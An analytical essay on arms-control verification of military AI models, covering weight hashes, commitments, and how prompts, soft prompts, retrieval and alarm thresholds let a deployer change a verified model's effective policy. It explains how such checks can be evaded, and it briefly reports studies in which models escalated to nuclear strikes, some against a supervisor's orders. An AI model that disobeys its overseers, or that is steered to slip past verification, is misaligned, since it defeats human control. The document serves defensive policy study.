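# Deployer control over the inputs and configuration of a verified military AI model

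## What checking a model's weights proves and what it leaves open

Armed forces now use AI models for work that analysts and staff officers once did. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations and command and control among the uses. Rival states may come to want limits on such systems, but a limit means little if neither side can check it. A state could offer to prove that its military runs an agreed model whose weights, or internal numbers, nobody has altered. The value of that proof depends on how much of the system's behaviour the model determines, and how much comes from what the military feeds into the model and builds around it.

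The example throughout is a missile-warning centre. State A, the deployer, runs a model that assesses missile warnings and recommends a response, and it chooses the model's inputs and settings. It promises State B, the verifier, that the model is the disclosed one and not a harsher one, and State B wants proof of what is running. "Disclosed" means that State B has its own copy of the model and can test it for as long as it likes.

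State B has reason to care which model it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations from 2024 in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated early, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Nobody had trained those models to be aggressive, so a state that wanted an aggressive model could presumably produce one that behaves more dangerously.

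### Weights, hashes and commitments

A model of this kind consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone changes them. Running the finished model is called inference. The program uses the weights to turn an input into an output, such as a probability of attack or a paragraph of advice. The same weights can compute something different under another inference program, so a serious check must cover the program too. The discussion below assumes that it does.

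The check uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to construct two files with the same fingerprint. Doing so by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

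*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two states could check a model's weights. The machine that runs the model hashes the weights and code and signs the result with a private key held in the chip. An inspector then compares the hash with one taken elsewhere, for instance during the model's safety tests. The comparison is easier for State B, which can hash its own copy. If the hashes match and the attestation hardware reports accurately, the warning centre has loaded exactly the model that State B has been testing.

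Comparing hashes shows only whether two models are identical. A model with one weight changed in the last decimal place fails the comparison, and so does a model retrained for aggression. Every routine update therefore causes a mismatch, so State A has to disclose the new version or stop updating. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof records of a model's changes, which could show whether one model is a slightly altered descendant of another, but they consider the security of such records unsolved.

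The words "and no harsher one" are harder to check than the rest of the promise because they mean that no harsher model is in use. A matching hash shows that the agreed model is on the machine that reported it, but a second model on a machine in the next building would not change that hash. Scher and Thiergart describe the same difficulty with any rule about models in use, because the verifier has to know of every running copy before it can tell what the copies do. State B has a harder task, since it also has to rule out every other model.

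A commitment does a similar job for data that State A will not disclose. Suppose the centre sounds an alarm when a score exceeds v, and State A wants to keep v secret but prove later that v never changed. State A picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r, v), where H is the hash function, and publishes c. Later it reveals r and v, and State B recomputes the hash. State A cannot switch to a different v afterwards, because it would need another pair that gives the same c. The random number prevents State B from finding v by trial and error. If v runs from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, there are only 101 possibilities, and without r State B could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matches c. A commitment proves that State A fixed a value by a certain date, but not that the centre used that value or that the value was moderate.

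These checks are only as reliable as the cryptography they use. Anthropic (2026) announced on December 5, jointly with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Those standards use common hash functions as building blocks, which suggests that hashing is sound. The signature a chip uses to certify a hash is more likely to be the weak point, so a new agreement would benefit from requiring a post-quantum signature.

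### The system around the model

The model is one of several steps between an event in the world and an action by State A. Let x be the state of the world (missiles in flight, or none).

| Part | What it does | In the warning centre | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Turns the world into sensor data, s = S(x) | Which satellites and radars report, and how software cleans their signals | State A |
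| R | Retrieval: picks documents to go with the data, d = R(s) | A search through intelligence files and notices of exercises | State A |
| p | Gives the model its instructions | A system prompt, the standing orders that a language model receives before each question | State A |
| M | Produces an output, y = M(p, d, s) | The disclosed model | The agreement; the hash proves it |
| G | Turns the output into an action, a = G(y) | Thresholds, filters, alarm routing, the duty officer | State A |

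Written as one formula, the system is a = G(M(p, R(S(x)), S(x))). Verification fixes M. The deployer chooses S, R, p and G.

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a hot plume over the sea, near one of State B's test ranges. State A has already made several choices that affect how its system will respond, and it could have made each of them differently without changing the model's weights. It has decided whether the model also receives data from the radar that could confirm the track, whether the document store holds State B's notice of a planned test, and whether the search will find that notice. Its instructions may tell the model to treat an unexplained launch as hostile, or to assume a test until a second sensor disagrees. If the model then returns a 60% probability of attack, the surrounding software will sound an alarm if State A set the threshold at 50%, but not if it set it at 90%.

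The formula is a simplification, but none of the details below change which part the hash covers. State A only partly controls S. It chooses the instruments and the processing, but what a plume looks like depends on physics and State B's conduct. Sampling settings, which control how much randomness enters a language model's wording, have no separate symbol and can be included in p. A working system may also call the model several times for one warning, and its actions change what it observes next. For example, if State A raises its alert level, State B will probably notice and react.

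State B learns a good deal about M from the check. It can give its copy any instructions, documents and sensor data it invents and see how the model responds. But it does not know which inputs State A's centre will supply in actual use, or what the centre's software will do with M's output.

### Effective policy

State B's real concern is how the situation in the world, x, determines the action, a, that State A's system takes. The effective policy is the full mapping from situations to actions that the complete system produces. As in machine learning, "policy" here means a rule that assigns an action to each situation, whether or not anyone has written it down.

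The model, M, differs from the effective policy because it only turns one set of data into another. It doesn't observe the world directly or take any action. Declared doctrine differs from both because it is what State A says it will do, for example that it will never launch on warning alone. State A can lie about its doctrine. Even sincere doctrine can differ from the effective policy because a contractor set a threshold badly or a sensor feed dropped out. Most doctrine is also too loosely worded to settle what happens at 60%.

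The word "harsher" in State A's promise also has to be defined in terms of the effective policy. The possible actions can be ranked from least to most severe: log the event, wake the duty officer, raise the alert level, recommend a launch. One policy is harsher than another if it never picks a less severe action in the same situation and sometimes picks a more severe one. This definition compares actions, not weights. It also leaves many pairs of policies unranked, such as when one responds more severely to submarines but less severely to bombers, so the two states would have to agree on scenarios and on how much each counts.

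Two constructed cases test whether the definition makes the right distinctions. In the first, two centres run the same verified weights, and the model returns a probability of attack. One centre sounds the alarm when the probability is 0.5 or more, and the other when it is below 0.5. The centres act in opposite ways in every situation, even though the hashes of their weights match. Nobody would build the second centre, but a realistic pair with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 shows the same problem. These centres agree when there is little sign of attack and when a mass attack is unmistakable, but they differ on the ambiguous warnings in between, which are the ones State B worries about.

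The second case can arise when the neurons in one layer of a neural network are reordered and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. The network computes the same function as before, apart from rounding. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and each generally produces a different file with a different hash. The second case can also arise when two models compute different functions. If one model gives 0.97 where another gives 0.91, and the alarm threshold is 0.9, the centre acts the same way with either. If their scores fall on the same side of the threshold in every situation, the two effective policies are identical. A hash comparison would still report a violation, even though State B would be exactly as safe as before.

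Matching weights are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for matching effective policies. Checking them is still useful because it rules out retraining the model to make the system harsher, which is an attractive method because it could hide the change in billions of numbers that nobody can read. The check also makes State B's tests informative, since whatever State B learned about M under given instructions and data still holds in the warning centre under the same instructions and data. If the two states dispute an incident, State B could also run its own copy of the model on a record of the inputs and see whether the model produced the output. That depends on State A keeping an honest record and handing it over, which no hash of the weights can ensure.

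### Agreements in force and proposals for new ones

No agreement in force in December 2026 requires a state to prove which model its military runs, and none deals with how the model is configured. The closest political contact is between the United States and China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Lonergan points out that the AI channel and its accompanying dialogue have no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that give rivals more information about each other without limiting what either may build.

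In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's account doesn't say how this would be checked, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. In the notation above, the promise concerns G, meaning who stands between the model's output and the action. A centre that ran an approved model with nobody in the loop would break the understanding but still pass any check on the model's weights.

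Wider talks are at an earlier stage. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, and that Russian opposition had weakened this commitment.

Nuclear arms control offers a model for verification, though less of it remains in force since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that could reveal harmful behaviour before it happens. A model's identity is arguably easier to verify than a missile's, since a hash distinguishes two lookalike models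 more sharply than any radiation detector distinguishes two missiles. But identifying a model reveals much less about what a warning centre will do with it than identifying a missile reveals about what the missile can do.

Most research on how states could verify AI agreements concerns the development of very powerful models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that rely on controlling hardware. The measures it lists include inspectors in data centres, chip registries, proofs of how a model was trained, and satellite surveillance for hidden sites. None of its categories covers the instructions or inputs of a model in use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses limits on research, which would not apply to a finished model in a warning centre.

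The broadest proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which covers rules on models, data and code. Its "data" explicitly includes the prompts and inputs of a deployed model, which would cover p, d and s, but its "code" means mainly the algorithms used in training, which leaves out much of G. The larger obstacle is scale, because the proposed methods target activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, while a centre that assesses a few warnings a day might need only a handful. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this in their entry on military limits, where they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. They think two of their six approaches, security features inside the chips and devices that intercept traffic between chips, might also work for small deployments.

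*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a scheme that covers inputs more directly. The verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator must later show, on request, that its declared work accounts for that traffic. In State A's case, this would expose a prompt or sensor feed that State A had not declared. The scheme does not assess whether the declared work is acceptable, so a harsh prompt that State A declared honestly would pass.

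The location of the machines is another problem, and a political one. Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military installations because inspection is much harder there. A missile-warning centre is such an installation, and State A is unlikely to move it to make inspection easier.

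## How much behaviour fixed weights can rule out in theory

A sceptic in State B's government could go further and argue that verified weights constrain nothing at all. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's weights fix only a map from inputs to outputs.
2. The deployer chooses much of the input.
3. For some models, a suitable input produces any behaviour in a broad class.
4. For those models, therefore, the weights alone rule out no behaviour in that class.

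The logic is valid, and the warning centre satisfies the first two premises. State A only has to put a block of its own input in front of the sensor data and doesn't need to control what its sensors report, because in both theorems below a single prompt works for every input that follows it.

Mathematicians have proved that, for certain models, a suitable input can produce any behaviour. This is surprising, because one would expect a model trained to be cautious to keep some of its caution whatever the prompt.

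### A program written as a prompt

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right text prompt. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. A computable function is any rule that a computer program could carry out with enough time and memory, which includes every warning policy that State A could automate.

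The prompt in this proof is a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a small programming language for an imaginary machine with two tapes, each a row of cells holding 0 or 1. An instruction can move along a tape, write a 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds, or halt. The programs, inputs and record of the machine's steps can all be written with only 23 symbols. The transformer reads the program and writes out the machine's steps one at a time, using the record so far to determine the next instruction and the contents of each cell.

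The weights of this transformer let it run the program specified in the prompt. State B can therefore check the weights accurately without learning which program the model will run, just as it could identify a computer's processor without learning anything about its software.

The prompt can get long. A standard two-tape machine with 100 working states becomes a program of 2,701 instructions, and a jump over 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 "+" signs. Running the program also takes time, because the transformer has to write out the intermediate steps. A transformer that must answer immediately can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd for inputs of every length.

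The proof also makes assumptions that no military model meets. Qiu and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand so that it would run programs. The network uses exact arithmetic, attends only to the highest-scoring earlier positions (real models spread attention over many), and always outputs the top-scoring symbol. The theorem therefore shows that a fully programmable transformer exists, but not that the model State A disclosed is one.

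### Text prompts and soft prompts

The other theorem relies on a different kind of prompt. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, in a table. This table is part of the weights, so a text prompt can only select vectors from a set that the hash has already fixed.

With a soft prompt, the deployer bypasses the embedding table and inserts vectors of its own choice directly into the model, before the vectors for the ordinary text. Suppose the table had only two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A text prompt could supply only those two vectors, in any order, while a soft prompt could also supply (0.3, −7). The weights and their hash are the same in both cases.

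Soft prompts are also easier to optimise than text prompts. The deployer can adjust each number slightly, see whether the output improves, and repeat, which is how developers train weights. A search over text can't make such small adjustments because it has to switch from one word to another.

The resulting vectors have no reliable translation into words. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) describes experiments with soft prompts trained to change a fixed model's answers to logic puzzles. Short, irrelevant phrases in plain language sometimes changed individual answers too, but their effects did not transfer as the trained vectors' effects did. Replacing each vector with the nearest word gives at best a rough idea of what the prompt does, so an inspector would have to run the model to find out.

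### Steering an untrained network

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that soft prompts can steer an untrained transformer with a single layer and random weights. With probability 1, a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any Hölder function on a compact manifold. A compact manifold is a smooth, bounded surface, such as a sphere, on which the inputs lie. A Hölder function has no jumps, because two inputs a distance r apart have outputs that differ by at most L·r^α, for some constant L and an exponent α between 0 and 1. An example would be a threat score that rises gradually with the evidence.

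The proof rests on a similarity between attention and an older statistical method. When this network processes a query x, it scores every prompt vector against x, exponentiates the scores and uses the results as weights in an average. The Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator, which dates from 1964, is also a weighted average. It starts from n support points x₁, …, xₙ with known labels y₁, …, yₙ, and gives nearby points more weight:

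K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

Suppose the centre summarises its sensor evidence as one number from 0 (nothing unusual) to 1 (an unmistakable attack). The model turns that number into a threat score. State A uses two support points and a bandwidth of 0.2, and the evidence is 0.4.

| Support point | Distance from 0.4 | Weight in the average | Label | Swapped label |
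|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | e^−0.5 ≈ 0.607 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | e^−2 ≈ 0.135 | 1 | 0 |

The threat score is 0.135 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 0.18. If State A swaps the labels, the score becomes 0.607 / 0.742, or about 0.82. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the swapped centre raises an alarm at 0.4 and the original does not. The swapped centre also raises no alarm when the evidence is strong. The two centres again behave in opposite ways, this time with the same threshold as well as the same weights.

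Hsu and Lai make a random network behave like this by solving a small set of equations for each prompt vector. Once the square in the formula is expanded, the part that is the same for every support point cancels out. This leaves a score of 5x − 0.5 for the point at 0.2 and 20x − 8 for the point at 0.8. At x = 0.4 these scores are 1.5 and 0, which give the same ratio of weights as the table. Each prompt vector therefore has three targets: the slope of its score, the constant in its score and its label. The targets are 5, −0.5 and 0 for the first vector and 20, −8 and 1 for the second. To swap the labels, State A changes the last target in each set and solves again.

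A vector with hundreds of adjustable numbers can easily satisfy three equations. A solution exists as long as none of the equations is redundant, which is true with probability 1 when the weights are random. In general, an input with d numbers leads to d + 2 equations. The network also mixes in an unwanted term from the query itself. Hsu and Lai add a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which shrinks that term relative to the others by a factor of e^β, or almost 3,000 when β = 8.

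More support points allow more complicated functions, but the prompt grows quickly because each point requires its own vector. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where d is now the dimension of the surface. If α is 1, halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors on a two-dimensional surface, 64 times as many in ten dimensions and 2,048 times as many in twenty. The numbers inside the vectors must also grow, although wider networks reduce this growth up to a point.

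Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a function defined on a sphere, and the prompted network was almost indistinguishable from the kernel estimator. They also tried to find prompts by ordinary gradient training. This learned nothing useful when every part of the network was random, even though the equations had already produced a working prompt. The failure was probably numerical, but a similar one could prevent State A from finding a prompt that exists. State B could also search its own copy, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

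The sceptic is right about this network, since its random weights contain no policy and its behaviour comes entirely from the prompt. But no warning centre would use a single layer of random weights, and Hsu and Lai leave open whether the result extends to networks with many layers and the other components of a modern transformer.

### What prompts can reach in trained models

A version of the result does hold for trained models. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) describes a system prompt that makes Meta's Llama 4 carry out all 1,857 rules of a simple symbol-rewriting system. Each rule reads two symbols and adds one or two to the end of a growing string. A program outside the model repeatedly feeds it the next pair, and applied this way, the rules can simulate any computer program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models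 are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) describes an earlier prompt that does the same for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a system of 2,027 rules. Both prompts are plain text, and neither team changed the weights.

This is less alarming for State B than it sounds. The model acts as a lookup table, and its training on intelligence reports or missile warnings plays no part. The policy comes from the string that State A loads at the start. Each call applies only one rule, so even a short program would need a great many calls, and the string must be free to grow without limit. State A could run its own program faster and more simply on an ordinary computer.

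Lewandowski and colleagues also got untrained networks to apply all the rules, by training a codebook that translates the symbols into inputs the network handles correctly. They conclude that training the network adds "programmability", meaning it makes a prompt for a given behaviour easier to find. This seems the more useful way to think about verified weights. Even if the weights don't make a behaviour impossible, they affect how long a prompt it takes, how hard that prompt is to find and how reliably it works.

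Trained models also have limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. A network trained this way behaves much like an ideal statistician who treats the prompt as evidence about the coin. After six flips with one head, the ideal prediction is a 25% chance of heads on the next flip, and if the seventh flip is also a head, the prediction rises to 33%. Even the best prompt of six flips is too short to make the network predict as though it knew the bias was 0.2, but a soft prompt of six vectors did so.

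But no prompt, soft or otherwise, could make the network predict optimally for a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. A good predictor for that coin has to consider both values at first and then settle quickly on one, but evidence from flips can only concentrate belief around a single value. Retraining the weights solved the problem. Genewein and colleagues expect a similar limit for tasks that differ substantially from the training data, though they note that for the largest models it is hard to say what counts as new.

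A prompt can't always do what retraining can, so a check that rules out retraining does remove some of State A's options. But it may not remove the dangerous ones. A model trained on a good deal of military history can already treat an ambiguous launch as hostile, so State A may be able to get that behaviour with a prompt alone.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured which outputs short prompts can produce in real language models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens to put in front of each passage so that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the article, they succeeded at least 97% of the time in all three models they tested. For the 75 tokens that a model already ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the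 time. For tokens drawn from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Some of the tokens that a model had ranked least likely still became its top prediction with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They suggest that single-word answers are easy to control. If the warning model answers "attack" or "test", both words are probably already among its most likely replies. But the models tested are old and small by 2026 standards, and Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new prompt for every passage. State A needs one standing prompt that produces the answers it wants for all the warnings its centre might receive, which is much harder. It could switch prompts for each warning, but then the software that selects the prompt makes the decision and the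 model only repeats it.

Because a model's wording is partly random, almost any sentence has a small chance of appearing. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) therefore calls a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt produces it almost surely. State A would want a prompt to come close to this standard before relying on it, but State B has reason to worry about much lower probabilities if the sentence recommends a launch.

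In more recent measurements, control varied with the model and the prompt. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to write stories at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. With five examples in the prompt, two of the models could reach the whole range from at least 90% of starting conversations. Without examples, none of them could. Larger models were easier to steer, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

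The same work gives State B a way to test its own copy, though the guarantee is weaker than it looks. To find every category of output that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

and N is the number of categories. Suppose State B takes one ambiguous warning, draws instructions at random from a large collection and records whether the model recommends a launch. There are two categories. If at least 1% of the instructions lead to a launch recommendation, 368 draws will turn one up with a probability of at least 95%. But State A doesn't choose its instructions at random. If only one instruction in a million has this effect, State A can use exactly that one, and State B would need about 3.7 million draws to have the same chance of finding it. Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not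 carry over to a different distribution of inputs.

Limiting the length of prompts provably rules out some behaviour. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2^16, so there are about 2^160 prompts of up to ten tokens. There are 2^200 ways to assign "alarm" or "no alarm" to each of 200 distinct warnings. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, each prompt produces at most one of these assignments, so prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at most about one in a trillion of them. This limit doesn't apply to the theorems because they allow prompts of any length.

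This count refutes the claim that a short text prompt can produce any behaviour, but it should give State B little comfort. Nearly all of the excluded rules are patternless lists of alarms and silences that nobody would want, and the rule State B fears is as simple as "when in doubt, assume an attack". The sceptic therefore needs only the weaker claim that some prompt within the limit makes this particular model behave harshly. Neither the theorems nor the count settles whether that is true, so testing it requires experiments on how models respond to different wording.

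### What State B gains from a text-only interface

State B could ask that the model accept only text, and the two states might write this limit into their agreement. Enforcing it would require the verified inference program to take token numbers as input and look up each token's vector itself.

The clearest gain is that Hsu and Lai's construction no longer works, because it needs vectors that will not generally be in the embedding table. State A also loses the extra power that Genewein and colleagues found in soft prompts of the same length. If State A disclosed its prompt, State B could read it. State B could replay a disclosed soft prompt on its own copy of the model too, but it would learn almost nothing from reading the vectors.

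Restricting State A to text also lets State B calculate a limit on what a prompt can do. Bhargava and colleagues proved this limit for one attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The sensor data and documents push the layer's output in some direction. If that push is too large and points too far away from the output State A wants, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The upper bound on the push that a prompt can correct is proportional to k and rises steeply with the size of the largest prompt vector. State A chooses that size when it uses a soft prompt, and can make it enormous. The largest vector in a text prompt comes from the table, so State B can look it up in its own copy and calculate the bound. The proof covers a single layer, and nobody has extended it to a complete model with dozens of layers, so it can't yet support a claim such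 as "this model will never recommend a launch on this evidence".

A text-only rule would still allow a wide range of behaviour, since the prompts for Llama 4 and Gemini were text, and so is Qiu and colleagues' program. Automated searches like the one Bhargava and colleagues ran can also return text that means nothing to a person. State B would do better to combine the rule with a limit on length, which rules out long programs and leaves fewer prompts to search.

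The rule is also harder to apply to a model that takes images or radar tracks directly. Such a model needs a component that converts measurements into vectors that don't come from the table of tokens. If the verified weights and code don't include that component, State A could replace it with one that inserts any vectors it chooses, which would let it use a soft prompt again.

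## System prompts and the framing of a question

State A's centre gives the model two kinds of text. The system prompt stays the same from one warning to the next, and might describe the model's job, the factors to weigh and the format of its answer. The user prompt changes with each warning, and might include a report of a plume near State B's test range and a request for a recommendation. The model receives both as parts of one input, although developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority.

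State A can use either the system prompt or the question to push the model towards force. It can give an order, such as "recommend a higher alert level unless a second sensor rules out an attack". It can also leave the choice to the model but describe the situation so that force looks appropriate, for example by adding that analysts see the launch as a threat to national survival. Researchers call this second method framing. It changes the wording but not the evidence or the available actions.

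An agreement can deal with orders in the system prompt fairly easily, because State B can read them and the two states can list the ones they forbid. Framing is harder to forbid because the sentence that frames the question may be true. Some of State A's analysts probably do see any unexplained launch as a threat to survival, and State A would never accept a rule against telling its own model that they do.

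### Measuring the effect of framing

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play national decision-makers. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The system prompt gave each copy its role and its list of actions, and the user prompt reported events. They warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results. A long wargame is also a poor way to measure such effects, because one changed sentence can change a move, which changes the next day's events, and after a week the games with and without the change have little in common.

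*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single questions instead. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation in a crisis, and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and starting one's own. Substituting different countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

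In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five actions: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The nuclear-option rate is the share of answers in which the model chose either of the last two. In one scenario, the model had to advise a country that had lost half of its nuclear arsenal to an enemy's conventional strikes.

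Each escalation prompt came in three versions. The plain version contained only the scenario. The second added one sentence that presented the situation as a threat to the country's survival and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The third replaced the strategic strike with a tactical one, which uses a smaller weapon. None of the added sentences contained an instruction about what to recommend.

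The table compares the plain version with the strategic-strike version. It also shows how the rate depended on the country the model was advising, and how consistent the five answers were. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Plain | Strategic-strike version | Change (points) | Advising the US | Advising North Korea | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
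|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | +1.1 | 8% | 14% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 24% | +8.3* | 13% | 39% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 10% | +1.7 | 6% | 20% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 13% | 0.0 | 10% | 33% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21% | 25% | +4.1* | 13% | 55% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 17% | +4.2* | 10% | 30% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 10% | −0.5 | 6% | 25% | 36% | 20% |
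| Qwen3 | 14% | 17% | +2.2 | 12% | 33% | 37% | 27% |

The two sentences significantly raised the nuclear-option rate for three of the eight models. The tactical version significantly affected only DeepSeek, whose rate rose by 5.4 points. Most of the increase must have come from threats, because no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its escalation answers.

Changing the country made a bigger difference. Across all eight models, the rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The models seem to draw on what they have learned about each country. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ, and Jensen and colleagues say their design can't separate reasonable differences from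 bias. Either way, two states could run the same verified model with the same instructions, and one could get nuclear recommendations three times as often because of its name. State B should therefore test its copy as an adviser to State A rather than to an unnamed country.

State A's influence could be greater than these figures suggest. Every model received the same short system prompt, which introduced it as an adviser on nuclear decisions, so the benchmark did not test the effect of a deployer rewriting that prompt. The specialists wrote sentences to represent ideas from the literature on nuclear strategy, and deliberately did not generate many versions and select the most effective. The sentence about survival never appeared without one about a nuclear strike, so its separate effect is unknown.

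The format also leaves out much of what a real adviser might do, such as asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers.

### Disagreement between runs

The models often changed their answers even when the scenario stayed the same. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones.

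Jensen and colleagues set the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, so the output could vary between runs. They also shuffled the five options every time, so part of the disagreement may reflect the order of the options. That part is probably small, because the models picked each position between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect.

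An earlier experiment compared the effects of chance and wording. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written advice on a crisis over Taiwan. They scored how much two pieces of advice differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words in a text with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing its meaning gave 0.37. They then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, with the temperature set to 0 to remove nearly all the randomness. For most of the models, rewording the prompt could change the advice more than random sampling did.

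A low temperature therefore makes a model give the same answer to exactly the same words, but its advice can still change when the wording does. An agreement that fixed the temperature but let State A choose the wording would remove the less important source of variation.

The disagreement between runs also makes it harder for State B to settle a disputed incident by replaying the recorded inputs on its own copy. If the copy's recommendation differs from the one State A reported, State A may have falsified the record, or the model may produce both answers on different runs. The two states would need to agree in advance on a temperature of 0 or record the random numbers used in sampling. State A could also exploit the variation by asking several times and keeping the answer it prefers, if the software around the model allows it.

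### Prompts with larger effects

Other experiments have found much larger effects than the benchmark did, sometimes from sentences that mention neither danger nor force.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed part of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800. In one version, each simulated country had to write strategies for de-escalation before it acted, which cut the average escalation score by 57%. In another, it had to think about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions from its adversaries, which cut the score by 28%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

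An official in State B would probably consider all three additions sensible. Nothing in the wording suggests that one works seven times as well as another. State B would have to run each version on its own copy of the model to find out, so it would need the exact text of State A's prompt, not a summary. However, the experiment covered only one small model, with ten games per version, and all three additions were meant to encourage restraint. Elbaum and Panter present the result as good news for armed forces that want a calmer adviser. They didn't test whether a similar addition would be as effective at encouraging escalation.

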